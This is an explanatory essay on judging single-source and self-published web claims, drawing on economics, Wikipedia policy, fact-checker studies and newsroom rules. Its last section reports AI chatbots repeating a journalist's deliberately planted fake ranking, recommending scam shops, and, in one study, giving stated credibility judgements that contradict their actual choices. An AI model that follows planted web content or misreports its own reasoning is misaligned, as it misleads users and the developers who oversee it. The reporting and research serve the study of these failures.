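Wikipedia's essay on self-descriptions rejects the idea that a source deserves extra trust about itself. It says that a sentence from the subject's website has no more inherent weight than one from a random personal website, and that editors should be more cautious with it because the subject has a stake. Even where the policy permits a self-description, the essay says, editors don't have to include it. Its example is an organisation that calls itself an incredible business opportunity, but that every reliable source calls a multi-level marketing scheme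 (a business in which sellers earn mainly by recruiting other sellers). Giving the organisation's version equal space would create a false balance.

The example is persuasive because it concerns a disputed judgement in which the organisation has a lot at stake. The essay is also mainly about how much room an encyclopedia should give a statement, and a true statement may deserve none. Its rule fails as advice on what to believe about dull facts. Suppose strangers state a small company's founding year correctly 60% of the time, while companies state their own correctly 95% of the time. If twenty years were equally likely beforehand, a reader should be 60% confident in the year on a stranger's page and 95% confident in the year on the company's page. The company therefore deserves much more weight than a random website on its founding year, though it may well deserve less on the quality of its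 sensor.

### Cheap talk

Economists have a theory of when to believe someone with a stake in the outcome. They call a message cheap talk if the receiver can't check it and the sender faces no penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much such a message can convey. In its model, a sender knows some quantity that the receiver doesn't and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing only its own part, the sender in effect divides the possible values into ranges and reveals only which range the true value falls in.

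Suppose each sensor has an accuracy score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and buyers try to estimate it as closely as they can. The company wants them to overestimate the score by 10 points, but no more, because disappointed customers return the product. It can't credibly announce the exact score. If buyers took the number at face value, the company would announce 70 for a sensor that scored 60. Once buyers learned to subtract 10, it would announce 80, and the number would soon be meaningless.

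Companies can still be honest if they use two vague words, "basic" for scores below 30 and "good" for scores above. Buyers estimate the middle of each range, 15 for "basic" and 65 for "good". A company that scores exactly 30 wants buyers to estimate 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Every company below 30 does better with "basic" and every company above 30 does better with "good", so none has a reason to lie, although buyers learn little from the words.

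The ranges can be finer when the two sides' interests agree more closely. If the company wanted buyers to overestimate by only 5 points, three words could work, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If it wanted 25 points or more, no boundary would work and buyers would learn nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* shows that there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything when sender and receiver want the same thing, and that messages convey no information when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

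The sensor maker and its customers largely share an interest in the address being correct, since both want customers to be able to find the company. The company's praise for its sensor is less informative. A firm that sells to each customer only once wants its sensor to look as good as possible whatever its real quality, so its praise is close to babbling, with a likelihood ratio of about 1: the firm would be about as likely to praise a bad sensor as a good one. A firm that depends on repeat orders has a reason not to oversell, so its description deserves somewhat more belief.

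People in laboratories behave roughly as the theory predicts. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as the two players' preferences moved apart. The receivers' actions also matched the true state less often, though this effect was weak between conditions with similar preference gaps and much clearer between conditions with very different gaps. An agent can therefore roughly separate authors whose interests are close to the reader's from those whose interests are far apart, but shouldn't give much weight to small differences.

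### Claims that somebody can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a scale with cheap talk at one end and verifiable disclosure, in which the sender may keep quiet but can't lie, at the other. The theory of verifiable disclosure goes back to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) place two kinds of company statement on this scale. The 8-K, a report that US listed companies file when something important happens, is somewhat verifiable, so it may be reasonable to assume it is truthful. Managers' earnings forecasts are less so, because a "safe harbor" rule gives them legal protection and the penalty for lying may be small.

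When companies can withhold a test score but can't falsify it, buyers can learn from their silence. For example, ten sensor makers might have certified scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and each can choose whether to publish. Buyers at first assume that any company that doesn't publish has the average score of 55, so the five companies above 55 publish. The remaining five average 30, so the companies with 40 and 50 publish too, because buyers would otherwise assume they scored 30. This repeats until only the company with a score of 10 hasn't published, and buyers can infer its score.

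An agent should be careful about inferring a bad score from a missing certificate. The inference holds only if every company has a score, buyers know that it has one, and publishing it is free. A two-person firm may never have paid for a certified test, in which case the lack of a certificate on its website is not evidence about the sensor. An agent that always made this inference would again penalise small organisations.

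Most claims on the web fall between the two ends, because lying carries some risk for the author. A false claim is profitable if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. If a lie would bring the sensor maker €20,000 in sales and exposure would cost it €200,000, lying is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 10%.

This explains why claim (d) deserves more belief than the boast, even though Wikipedia's conditions exclude both. Somebody at the university could notice a false listing and object, and any journalist could ask the university about it. To refute "the most accurate cheap sensor", a critic would have to test every cheap sensor, and the company could still argue about what counts as cheap. The credibility of claim (e) depends on its details. If the page names the laboratory and the date, the rival could disprove the story and perhaps sue. If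 it mentions only "independent tests", nobody knows which tests to check.

Being checkable makes a claim more credible only if its author would suffer from being found wrong. A company with staff, premises and a reputation has something to lose, but the owner of a website that will disappear next week has almost nothing. That owner can name a real university and a real laboratory with little risk, and the page will look just like an honest company's.

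True statements can still give an unfair picture, as when a company runs five tests and publishes only the best result. An agent can't detect this kind of selection by checking the published claims one at a time, so Wikipedia's condition on the article as a whole is useful here.

### Experts and exceptional claims

The exception for self-description covers only what sources publish about themselves. On other subjects, the verifiability policy lets editors use an established expert's self-published work if reliable, independent publications have already carried the expert's work in the relevant field. This earlier work gives the expert a track record that an unknown author lacks. Because it must be in the same field, the track record is for the same kind of claim, which is essential (see the previous section).

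Suppose the sensor maker's founder has published peer-reviewed papers on how humidity affects gas sensors, and writes on a personal blog that cheap sensors drift in damp weather. Under the policy, an editor could consider this claim reliable. The founder's opinion on air-quality law would not qualify. An agent also should not use the blog as evidence that the rival's sensor failed, because the founder, though an expert on sensors, is a competitor. Under the policy, sources with an apparent conflict of interest are questionable and cannot be used for contentious claims about others.

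The policy limits the use of experts' self-published work in two further ways. It bans using such work as a source about other living people, which kept out Timothy Snyder's newsletter. It also urges caution in general, because if information is worth including, someone else has probably published it independently. That is a fair assumption about a famous scientist's view on a major question, but it often fails in a specialism with three active researchers, where an agent that relied on it would exclude work by the people who know most.

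The policy requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims. Its warning signs include a surprising or important claim that mainstream sources haven't covered, and a disputed claim supported only by primary sources, self-published sources or sources with a conflict of interest. A claim that contradicts the prevailing view among specialists is also a warning sign, especially if its supporters allege a conspiracy to silence them.

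"Exceptional" can't simply mean improbable, because any particular founding year is improbable and nobody would demand several sources for it. Demanding them would be appropriate if the company claimed that its €50 sensor could detect cancer in a person's breath. Such a claim is usually false, like a report of drawing the one white ball from the urn, and many people also have a motive to make it.

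A sufficiently reliable source could establish even this claim alone, but an agent will hardly ever know that a self-published page is that reliable, so requiring several sources is a sensible default. The agent should apply this requirement less strictly when a claim surprises it only because the event happened after the model's training ended.

### Admissions

A company that publishes something damaging about itself is unlikely to have made it up. Suppose the sensor maker admits on its site that its sensor reads too high in fog, and that an agent would otherwise have put the chance of this fault at 10%. Perhaps only 30% of companies with the fault would admit to it, but about 0.3% of companies without it would report it by mistake. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which raises the agent's belief from 10% to 92%. The boast in the previous section also started at 10% but reached only 11%.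 An admission is strong evidence even if most companies with the fault wouldn't make one, because companies without the fault would do so far less often.

Wikipedia's warning signs for exceptional claims include reports of a statement that seems out of character, or that goes against an interest the speaker used to defend. When someone reports that a company admitted a fault, an agent has to decide whether the company really made the admission and, if it did, whether the admission is true. The company's interest in hiding its faults makes a genuine admission more credible, but it also makes the company less likely to have admitted anything. Someone else may have invented the admission, so the warning about reports is consistent with giving genuine admissions more weight.

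The admission is much weaker evidence if the agent finds it only on the rival's blog. Given the figures above, the chance that the sensor maker would ever publish such an admission is about 3%. If the rival would certainly report a real admission, and would invent one with a probability of 10% whether or not the fault exists, then the chance that the sensor maker really admitted the fault is only 25%. The chance that the sensor has the fault is 29%, compared with 92% when the agent read the admission on the company's own site. The agent should therefore look for the original statement, because finding it where the company normally publishes removes most of the doubt.

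Some doubt should remain, because not every apparent admission goes against the author's interest. "Our sensor is too sensitive for casual users," for example, is a boast. A seller may also concede a trivial flaw to make readers believe the praise around it. If a company suddenly publishes something that would ruin it, somebody else may have taken over its website.

### Impostors

All of this reasoning can fail if an impostor runs the site, because the interests and penalties it relies on belong to the real company. A website also can't prove its own identity, so an agent can believe "This is the official store" only if it already knows whose site it is reading. Some of a fake site's claims may still be accurate. Someone who copies the sensor maker's site will probably keep the correct founding year and change only where the payments go.

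Websites that impersonate brands are common. *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026) reported that the security firm Netcraft had identified 100,000 AI-generated websites impersonating almost 200 brands. AI systems direct users to some fake shops. TechSpot reported that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found links in ChatGPT's shopping results to clones of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The clones took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details.

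Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, measured how often AI chatbots recommend risky shopping sites. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Podqi asked the three chatbots the same questions about 151 brands. The brands included Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives examples of the questions, such as which websites are best for buying a brand and whether the brand ships internationally. Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. It counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or was an abandoned web address.

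Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Of the answers containing a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% advised against it. So about one in twenty of all the answers in the test recommended a risky site.

ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site, a higher rate than Perplexity or Gemini. If Podqi collected about as many answers from each chatbot, as the overall rate suggests, the combined rate for Perplexity and Gemini was only about 3%. Gemini's low overall rate therefore reflects how rarely it included a risky site, not an ability to recognise one.

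Podqi's report would fail Wikipedia's conditions. Podqi sells brand protection, so it gains if brands worry about chatbots, and its claims concern third parties. The news articles don't corroborate the figures, because they take them from Podqi. Still, the results deserve some credit. Podqi disclosed that the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, which hardly helps its sales. The companies it criticised also had a chance to respond, and none disputed the numbers in the replies that Antipov reports. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving accuracy and protection against scam sites, while Perplexity pointed to its results in independent tests and conceded that no service is perfectly accurate. But the test used prepared questions, so we can't tell from it how many real shoppers followed a bad link or lost money.

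Errors were most common where outside information was scarce. Risky addresses appeared in 16% of answers to questions about international delivery and regional websites, and the chatbots sometimes invented regional stores for brands that had none. In one case, Perplexity described an unrelated website as the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. A famous brand's real address appears in thousands of places, while the sensor maker's address may appear only on the company's own site, so an agent has little to compare it with.

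When a company closes or moves to a new web address, a scammer can register the old one. Links in old newspaper articles will then lead to the scammer's site, so an agent that confirms an address from an outside source also needs to know how recent that source is.

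## How do people and professional checkers judge an unfamiliar source?

For over seventy years, psychologists have studied how readers decide whether to believe unfamiliar authors. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an early experiment in which history students at Yale gave their opinions on current questions and rated how much they trusted many authors and publications. Five days later, a guest lecturer gave the class four articles on whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, who was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas.

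Each article came in a version for and a version against, and the experimenters varied the name printed at the end. The submarine article, for example, carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated trustworthy. The main results come from the 61 students who attended every session. After subtracting the readings that shifted the student's opinion away from the article, 23% of readings with a trusted name shifted it towards the article, compared with 6.6% of those with a distrusted name.

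The students understood the articles about equally well, answering 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 82% after a distrusted one. They took in what *Pravda* printed but discounted it. The source's effect varied widely by topic, from 36% against zero for the submarines to a small difference in favor of the distrusted source for the cinemas, and it had vanished four weeks later.

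Those students already had an opinion of *Pravda*, but a reader who comes across the sensor maker's website must form an opinion of the company from whatever is available. *Persuasive Technology*, a book by the psychologist B. J. Fogg, distinguishes four kinds of credibility that a website can have. The last column of the table below, which is not from Fogg, gives an estimate of what a dishonest publisher would need to fake each kind.

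| Kind of credibility | Where it comes from | Example | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed | General assumptions | A web address ending in .org | A small registration fee |
| Reputed | Endorsement by a third party | An award from *PC Magazine* | A picture of the award, unless the reader checks with the magazine |
| Surface | First impressions | A professional-looking design | A template or an AI system |
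| Earned | The reader's own experience over time | A site that has often proved right | Months or years of accurate pages |

Earned credibility is the hardest kind to fake, but an agent can't rely on it if it has never used the sensor maker's site. It can judge presumed and surface credibility immediately, but a dishonest publisher can fake both with almost no effort. An award displayed on the site is useful evidence only if the reader confirms it elsewhere, because until then it is just another of the company's claims about itself.

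People rely heavily on surface features, such as a site's design and its rank in search results. A Stanford University project found that many design decisions, including visual elements and the use of advertisements, affect how credible people find a site. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) reviews several studies of students with similar results. In one, Hargittai and colleagues watched over a hundred college students search the web and found that they largely treated sites ranked higher by Google as more reliable. In another, undergraduates clicked on the higher results even when these were less relevant to their task.

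### Fact-checkers, historians and students

To find out what skilled people do instead, Wineburg and McGrew recruited ten professional fact-checkers from news and political fact-checking organisations, ten historians with doctorates and university posts, and 25 first-year Stanford students. Historians seemed likely to do well because they routinely ask who wrote a document and why. Participants talked aloud as they worked on live websites, and they could go anywhere on the internet.

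In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of two American medical organisations. They had up to five minutes for each site and then had to say which was more reliable. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its article advised schools against programmes that single out any group of pupils as likely victims.

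All ten fact-checkers chose the Academy. Five historians would not choose between the two, and 15 of the 25 students chose the College. Many of those who trusted the College cited its official-sounding name, its logo, its .org address or its lack of advertisements. Seven historians commented on the article's references, which included respected journals. But two of the ten references were to Yahoo News blogs and one was to an online dictionary, and even a perfect list would have shown only what the author had cited.

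The fact-checkers left the page before reading it properly. One spent eight seconds there, then searched for the organisation's name and read about the split on Wikipedia, whose entry linked to a newspaper report and other documents. When this checker returned to the article, they noticed a phrase about not singling out any group and understood what it referred to. A reader who had stayed on the page could easily have missed the reference. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading because the checker opens new tabs alongside the original page instead of scrolling down it.

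In a second task, participants evaluated an article on minimumwage.com arguing against higher wages. According to its "About" page, the site is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a non-profit organisation sponsoring nonpartisan research. Neither minimumwage.com nor the institute's website discloses that both are the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. After five minutes, the researchers told anyone who had not reached the institute's website that somebody else paid for minimumwage.com, and gave them up to three more minutes to find out who.

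| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Never left the College's page | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 25 |
| Average score for judging the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to do so | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

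Four historians and 15 students did not get beyond the institute's description of itself or discover the firm behind it, even though most had received a strong hint.

The fact-checkers did use what the sites published about themselves. One went to the "About" page of minimumwage.com after six seconds, found the name of its parent institute and then read the institute's description of itself. The checker called that description "profoundly not helpful" and searched for what others had written. The checker used the institute's name, a true and plain fact that the site had little reason to invent, but gave no weight to the word "nonpartisan", which was praise. Wikipedia's rules on self-description draw a similar distinction.

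### What the comparison leaves open

A comparison of three professions can't show that lateral reading caused the fact-checkers' success, because they also knew far more about websites' leanings and could lose their jobs over errors. The two historians who left pages as quickly as the fact-checkers also judged the College correctly, which suggests that the method matters, but two people is a very small sample. Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that small samples can exaggerate differences and that other sites might have produced different results.

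The choice of sites matters more for a research agent. The two sites that most tested participants' judgement both made their publishers look more mainstream or more neutral than they were, and the honest site belonged to one of the best-known medical bodies in the world. No task included an honest but unknown publisher. The study therefore measured how well people avoid being fooled, but not how often they would wrongly dismiss an honest small company.

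A third task gives some idea of that other error. Participants read a news report about a lawsuit that nine Californian school students had brought over teachers' job protection, and had five minutes to find out who paid the legal bill. The answer was David Welch, a technology entrepreneur who founded the campaign group Students Matter. This time the Stanford students were the fastest, averaging 1 minute 42 seconds against the fact-checkers' 2 minutes 8 seconds. One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a website that a teachers' union had set up to oppose the lawsuit, and accepted it without comment.

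The union's website correctly named Welch, but Wineburg and McGrew gave only one point out of four to anyone who found the name solely on a questionable site. They gave full marks to those who confirmed it with an established news organisation and another source. On this scale the fact-checkers averaged 3.6 and the students 2.3. The scale measures how well people supported their answer as well as whether it was correct. That is reasonable when confirmation takes a few seconds, as it did here. The scale would be a poor guide on a subject that no news organisation had covered, because an agent could score at most two points for a true answer.

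A search can also fail because it returns bad results. One historian tried to read laterally about minimumwage.com but typed the name as "minimum wage.com", without quotation marks, and the whole first page of results came from the organisation under investigation. Adding the word "conservative" brought up another useless page, so the historian gave up and went back to the site to assess its research. A better search would have put the name in quotation marks and added a word such as "funding". The fact-checkers were also slower to click. One spent nearly 20 seconds scanning the results about the lawsuit and skipped the first three, which all had ties to Students Matter.

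Better search terms help only when somebody else has written about the publisher. However well the agent words a search for the small sensor maker, it may find only the company's own pages. As in the earlier example of the village firm's founding year, this lack of independent coverage is almost no evidence against the company. Lateral reading can expose a lobbying firm in two minutes because journalists have already investigated it, but the agent learns nothing new by using the method on an organisation that nobody has investigated.

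### Newsroom rules for a lone source

Journalists often have a source whose claims nobody else can confirm, and their employers have written rules for such cases. The strictest rules apply to anonymous sources, whose names the reporter knows but withholds from readers.

The Associated Press (2024) allows anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion, is vital to the report, is unavailable any other way and comes from a reliable source in a position to know. Even then, it normally requires more than one source and tells reporters to hold the story while they look for others. In rare cases it accepts one source, when an authoritative figure gives information "so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy". Reuters' *Standards & Values* permits a story from a single anonymous source in exceptional cases, if the information is credible and the source is trusted and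 has direct knowledge. NPR, the American public radio network, asks whether the reporter could get the information from anyone else and doesn't set a number of sources, according to *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025).

| Organisation | What a lone anonymous source must have | Who approves | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Authority and very detailed information | A news manager, who must know the source's identity | Why the source is anonymous, what makes the source credible and, where relevant, the source's motive |
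| Reuters | A record of trust and direct knowledge | Someone with special authority over single-source stories | As much about the source as possible, and what the reporter doesn't know |
| NPR, according to Ashford-Grooms | Credibility, a position to know, and something to lose from being named | Specific senior editors | A specific reason for anonymity and as much about the source as is safe |

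All three organisations sometimes accept a lone source, so professional practice doesn't treat every uncorroborated claim as worthless. The Online News Association notes that some newsrooms are stricter and require two sources for every fact, perhaps with an exception for a source of unimpeachable accuracy. It also recommends asking sources "How do you know that?", which many reporters forget to do. Even a senior official may be passing on an unverified report from a subordinate.

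An agent can also ask how the publisher of a web page knows what it claims. If the sensor maker's page doesn't explain how the company learned that a rival's sensor had failed a test, the agent has good reason to withhold the claim.

A company that publishes under its own name is closer to a named source than an anonymous one, because somebody is answerable for what it publishes. The rules for such sources mostly concern attribution. The Associated Press's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources?* requires reporters to attribute any disputable fact they did not witness or confirm themselves, in the sentence where it first appears. The agency also wants readers to know when a quotation comes from a written document such as a press release. By these standards, a reporter could print the sensor maker's claim to be the most accurate if the sentence attributed the claim to the company.

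A page whose author nobody can identify is worse than an anonymous source, whose identity the reporter at least knows. The Associated Press bans quoting social media posts by people whose real identity is unknown. An agent that applied this ban to everything it reads would lose a lot of useful material, including software documentation and specialist blogs written under pseudonyms. The ban makes more sense for claims that could damage someone, where the author's identity and motive matter most.

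The agency's exception for very detailed information works in a newsroom because a manager knows who the source is and can judge whether that person could have such details. Without that knowledge, detail proves little, as with the invented date of the rival's failed test, especially since a language model can produce a page of dates, names and measurements in seconds.

### *Rolling Stone* and a single source

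In November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", an article by Sabrina Rubin Erdely. The article centered on a vivid account of the gang rape of a student at a University of Virginia fraternity house, according to NPR's *Report on retracted 'Rolling Stone' rape story cites 'systematic failing'* (2015). The magazine effectively withdrew that account within weeks, then asked Columbia University's journalism school to investigate what had gone wrong.

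Poynter (2015) summarises the review's finding that the article relied largely on one reluctant source, a student the magazine called Jackie, and that nobody could verify her account. Erdely had not contacted three people Jackie said she had spoken to on the night of the attack. According to UVA Magazine's *A Journalistic Failure* (2015), the three were friends of Jackie's whom the article described unflatteringly, and the failure to look for them was one of three major lapses in routine practice.

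The friends were the obvious people to ask, because they could have confirmed or contradicted Jackie's account of that night. Until somebody asked them, their silence was not evidence for it. An agent makes a similar mistake if it treats a company's claim about a customer as more credible because the customer hasn't denied it, when the customer may never have seen the page.

The way Erdely found the story may have added to the risk. Columbia Journalism Review's *Rolling Stone's investigation* begins with a July 2014 phone call in which Erdely told a university employee that she was looking for a single, emblematic case of rape at a college. A writer who searches for the case that best illustrates a point will tend to choose the most striking account, and an account can be striking because it is wrong. Searching this way weakens the resulting evidence, as it does when an agent searches for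 pages that support a claim.

*Rolling Stone*'s editors and fact-checkers all missed the mistake in its campus rape story. Reuters' *Rolling Stone rebuked by independent review of campus rape story* (2015) reported that the review blamed reporting, editing, supervision and fact-checking. But the magazine's staff disagreed about the cause. PressThink's *Rolling Stone's "A Rape on Campus"* (2015) quotes the head of fact-checking, Coco McPherson, who thought the magazine's policies had not failed and blamed decisions that people made because of the story's subject. The managing editor, Will Dana, rejected the reviewers' conclusion that the editors had staked the magazine's reputation on a single source. PressThink found it remarkable that the editors' plan for preventing another such mistake amounted to not repeating it.

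McPherson may be right that the written policies were adequate. If so, adding a rule on sources to an agent's prompt may not be enough to make it reliable. A rule that waives corroboration when a source seems convincing enough will fail whenever a false account is convincing. A better rule specifies the check, such as finding the people who were present and asking them, and requires the reporter to record whether anyone did it. Steve Coll, one of the reviewers, told NPR that any one of several basic checks might have made the magazine stop and reconsider.

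The reviewers also worried that the article might have strengthened the false impression that people often invent rape allegations. Publishing one unreliable account can therefore make readers less willing to believe true ones. The two errors an agent has to balance are connected in the same way, because a user who catches an agent repeating planted content may stop believing it when it passes on a true claim from a small company.

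The review was an unusual kind of self-published source, since *Rolling Stone* commissioned it and published it on its own website. Coronel, Coll and Kravitz, who wrote it, received the magazine's reporting records and drafts and could investigate whatever they thought relevant. The magazine agreed to publish the full text unedited after a legal review, and paid their expenses but no fee. Readers had good reason to trust the review's criticism of the magazine because *Rolling Stone* had given up most of its power to stop or soften the text.

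### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence analysts also receive reports from sources they can't fully check. Many armed forces use a grading scheme called the Admiralty code, in which an analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
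|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Two features of the code suit a research agent. It has a grade, F, for sources whose reliability can't be judged, so an analyst doesn't have to call an unknown source unreliable. It also reserves the top credibility grade, 1, for confirmed reports, so a claim with a single source can't get a 1, however good the source. An agent that knew nothing about the sensor maker could grade its founding year F2 and its claim about the rival F6, even though both came from the same website.

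A single score would hide such differences. Suppose a source that the agent trusts at 90% reports something with a prior probability of 1%, and a source that it trusts at 20% reports something with a prior probability of 60%. If an unreliable source would make either report half the time regardless of the truth, the formula given earlier for a witness of unknown reliability gives likelihood ratios of 19 and 1.5. The agent should then be 16% confident in the first report and 69% confident in the second, so ranking them by source alone would put them in the wrong order.

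The code has no rule for converting a letter and a number into a probability, so two analysts may disagree about whether a D2 report is more likely to be true than a B4. A single letter also can't describe a source that is honest about some subjects and not others, so an agent would have to give the sensor maker a separate letter for each kind of claim.

People also find it hard to judge a report without being influenced by its source. Hovland and Weiss asked their students whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion. The facts and conclusion were the same whichever source was named at the end, so the answers should not have depended on it. But among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought its conclusion was justified when the named source was trusted, and 51% when it was not. Among the other students, the figures were 50% and 37%.

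Those were students reading about current affairs, and trained analysts may do better. The students also had a sensible reason to doubt *Pravda*'s facts, but doubting the facts is different from judging whether the conclusion followed from them. The students' own opinions affected their answers about as much as the source's name did. An agent's designers could reduce the influence of the source's name by having the agent assess how well a claim fits with other evidence before it sees who published it, and grade the publisher separately. This would not reduce the influence of the agent's own prior opinions, which affect the credibility grade whether or not it knows the source.

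### What an agent can copy

Lateral reading suits an AI agent well. The fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before deciding who was behind minimumwage.com, and an agent can open six pages much faster than they could. It can also search in several languages, try many versions of a company's name and compare a website's current text with archived copies. It can make these checks for every source it cites, not only the suspicious-looking ones.

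An agent can also trace a claim back towards someone with direct knowledge, as one of the fact-checkers did. The checker read on SourceWatch, a website about lobbying groups, that the Employment Policies Institute was a front for a public relations firm. SourceWatch cited a radio report, so the checker opened it and searched the text for the institute's name. The report quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no sign that it had an office there. This took the checker little more than two minutes.

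But the decisive evidence existed only because a reporter had gone to the building. NPR's editors likewise check a source's identity by questioning the reporter who met the source, and a phone call to Jackie's friends might have stopped the *Rolling Stone* article. An agent that only reads the web usually can't call a witness, visit an office or put a sensor in a test chamber. It relies on other people to do these things and publish the results, and often nobody has done so for a small company.

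Neither more reading nor a second AI system reviewing the first one's work can replace those checks, because both rely on the same pages. But the agent can identify which check would settle the question. If the sensor maker's page names the laboratory where the rival's product failed, the agent can find the laboratory's contact details and suggest that the user ask whether the test took place. The university on the customer list could confirm in one email whether it ever bought a sensor.

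## What do AI agents do with a claim found on one page?

*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, by the BBC journalist Thomas Germain (February 2026), describes a test he ran on himself. He spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" and put it on his personal website. The article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters. It ranked Germain first, based on results from the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. The other reporters on the list were either invented or real people who had given permission.

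Less than a day later, Germain asked chatbots who the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists were. Google's Gemini app, ChatGPT and AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results, all repeated the ranking. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not. Some answers noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to take the page more seriously. The added words should have made no difference, because a liar would give the same assurance.

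Germain also invented a list of traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. His interviewer searched for them while recording Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, and AI Overviews described a Miami officer who kept three hoops spinning while directing traffic.

The trick was easy because the topic had no competing pages. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on it. A search could return little except Germain's article, and no model would have learned anything in training that contradicted it. There was still reason to doubt the article, because Germain had ranked himself first, as the sensor maker does in claim (c), and nobody else mentioned the championship. The supposed competitors write for a living, so if they had taken part in an international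 championship, another of them would almost certainly have written about it.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with a page about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain told Scientific American that the main reason was probably the other pages that by then mentioned his victory, including his own BBC article, in which he called it a lie. If he is right, an article debunking the claim helped lead the chatbot to repeat it.

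Germain and others asked the question several times, but a few trials of one joke are too few to show how often chatbots accept such a claim. No true page existed, so the trials also don't show what a chatbot does when a true page competes with a false one. Claude's answer doesn't prove good judgement either, since a chatbot that never found the page, or that ignored all personal websites, would have done equally well.

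The trick matters more when companies use it to promote their products. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which roughly 44% of ChatGPT's answers about the best product of some kind cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first. Such a ranking is another example of claim (c), with a likelihood ratio close to 1. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google has since updated its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, though Google describes the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced.

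### Which source does a model follow?

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how language models choose between two sources that disagree. They used tables describing 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities, and replaced one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or headquarters location, with another plausible value. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Because everything in the tables was fictional, a model could not have learned the right answer in training.

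The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users. They then asked a multiple-choice question and measured how far the names moved the answer:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives 2011 a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 65% when the 2011 table is labelled with a government agency's name and the other with a social media user's, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer because of its position.

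All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. Newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers also did better.

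Repeating a table overturned the ranking of sources. When the models saw one government table and two identical copies of a table from the same social media user, every model switched to the user's version, and the extra copy moved the answer by 30 points on average. Two copies from two different users moved it by 34 points. But when the table appeared only once, with both users' names above it, the answer moved by only 6 points and the models stayed with the government's version. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. Under the odds rule, they should do the opposite. A second copy from the same author adds no evidence, because the author could post it again whether or not it was true, but a second person might know something.

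Telling models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues cut the effect by up to 79% by retraining one small model to give the same answer with and without repetition and adding a prompt about credibility.

The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' earlier choices. Testing 13 models on 15 comparisons, such as older against younger people, gave 195 cases. In 139 of them, the reply favoured the same source as the earlier choices, but more strongly. In 38, about one in five, the model named one source as more credible but had favoured the other in its choices. Developers therefore need to observe how an agent uses sources, because its own account may be wrong.

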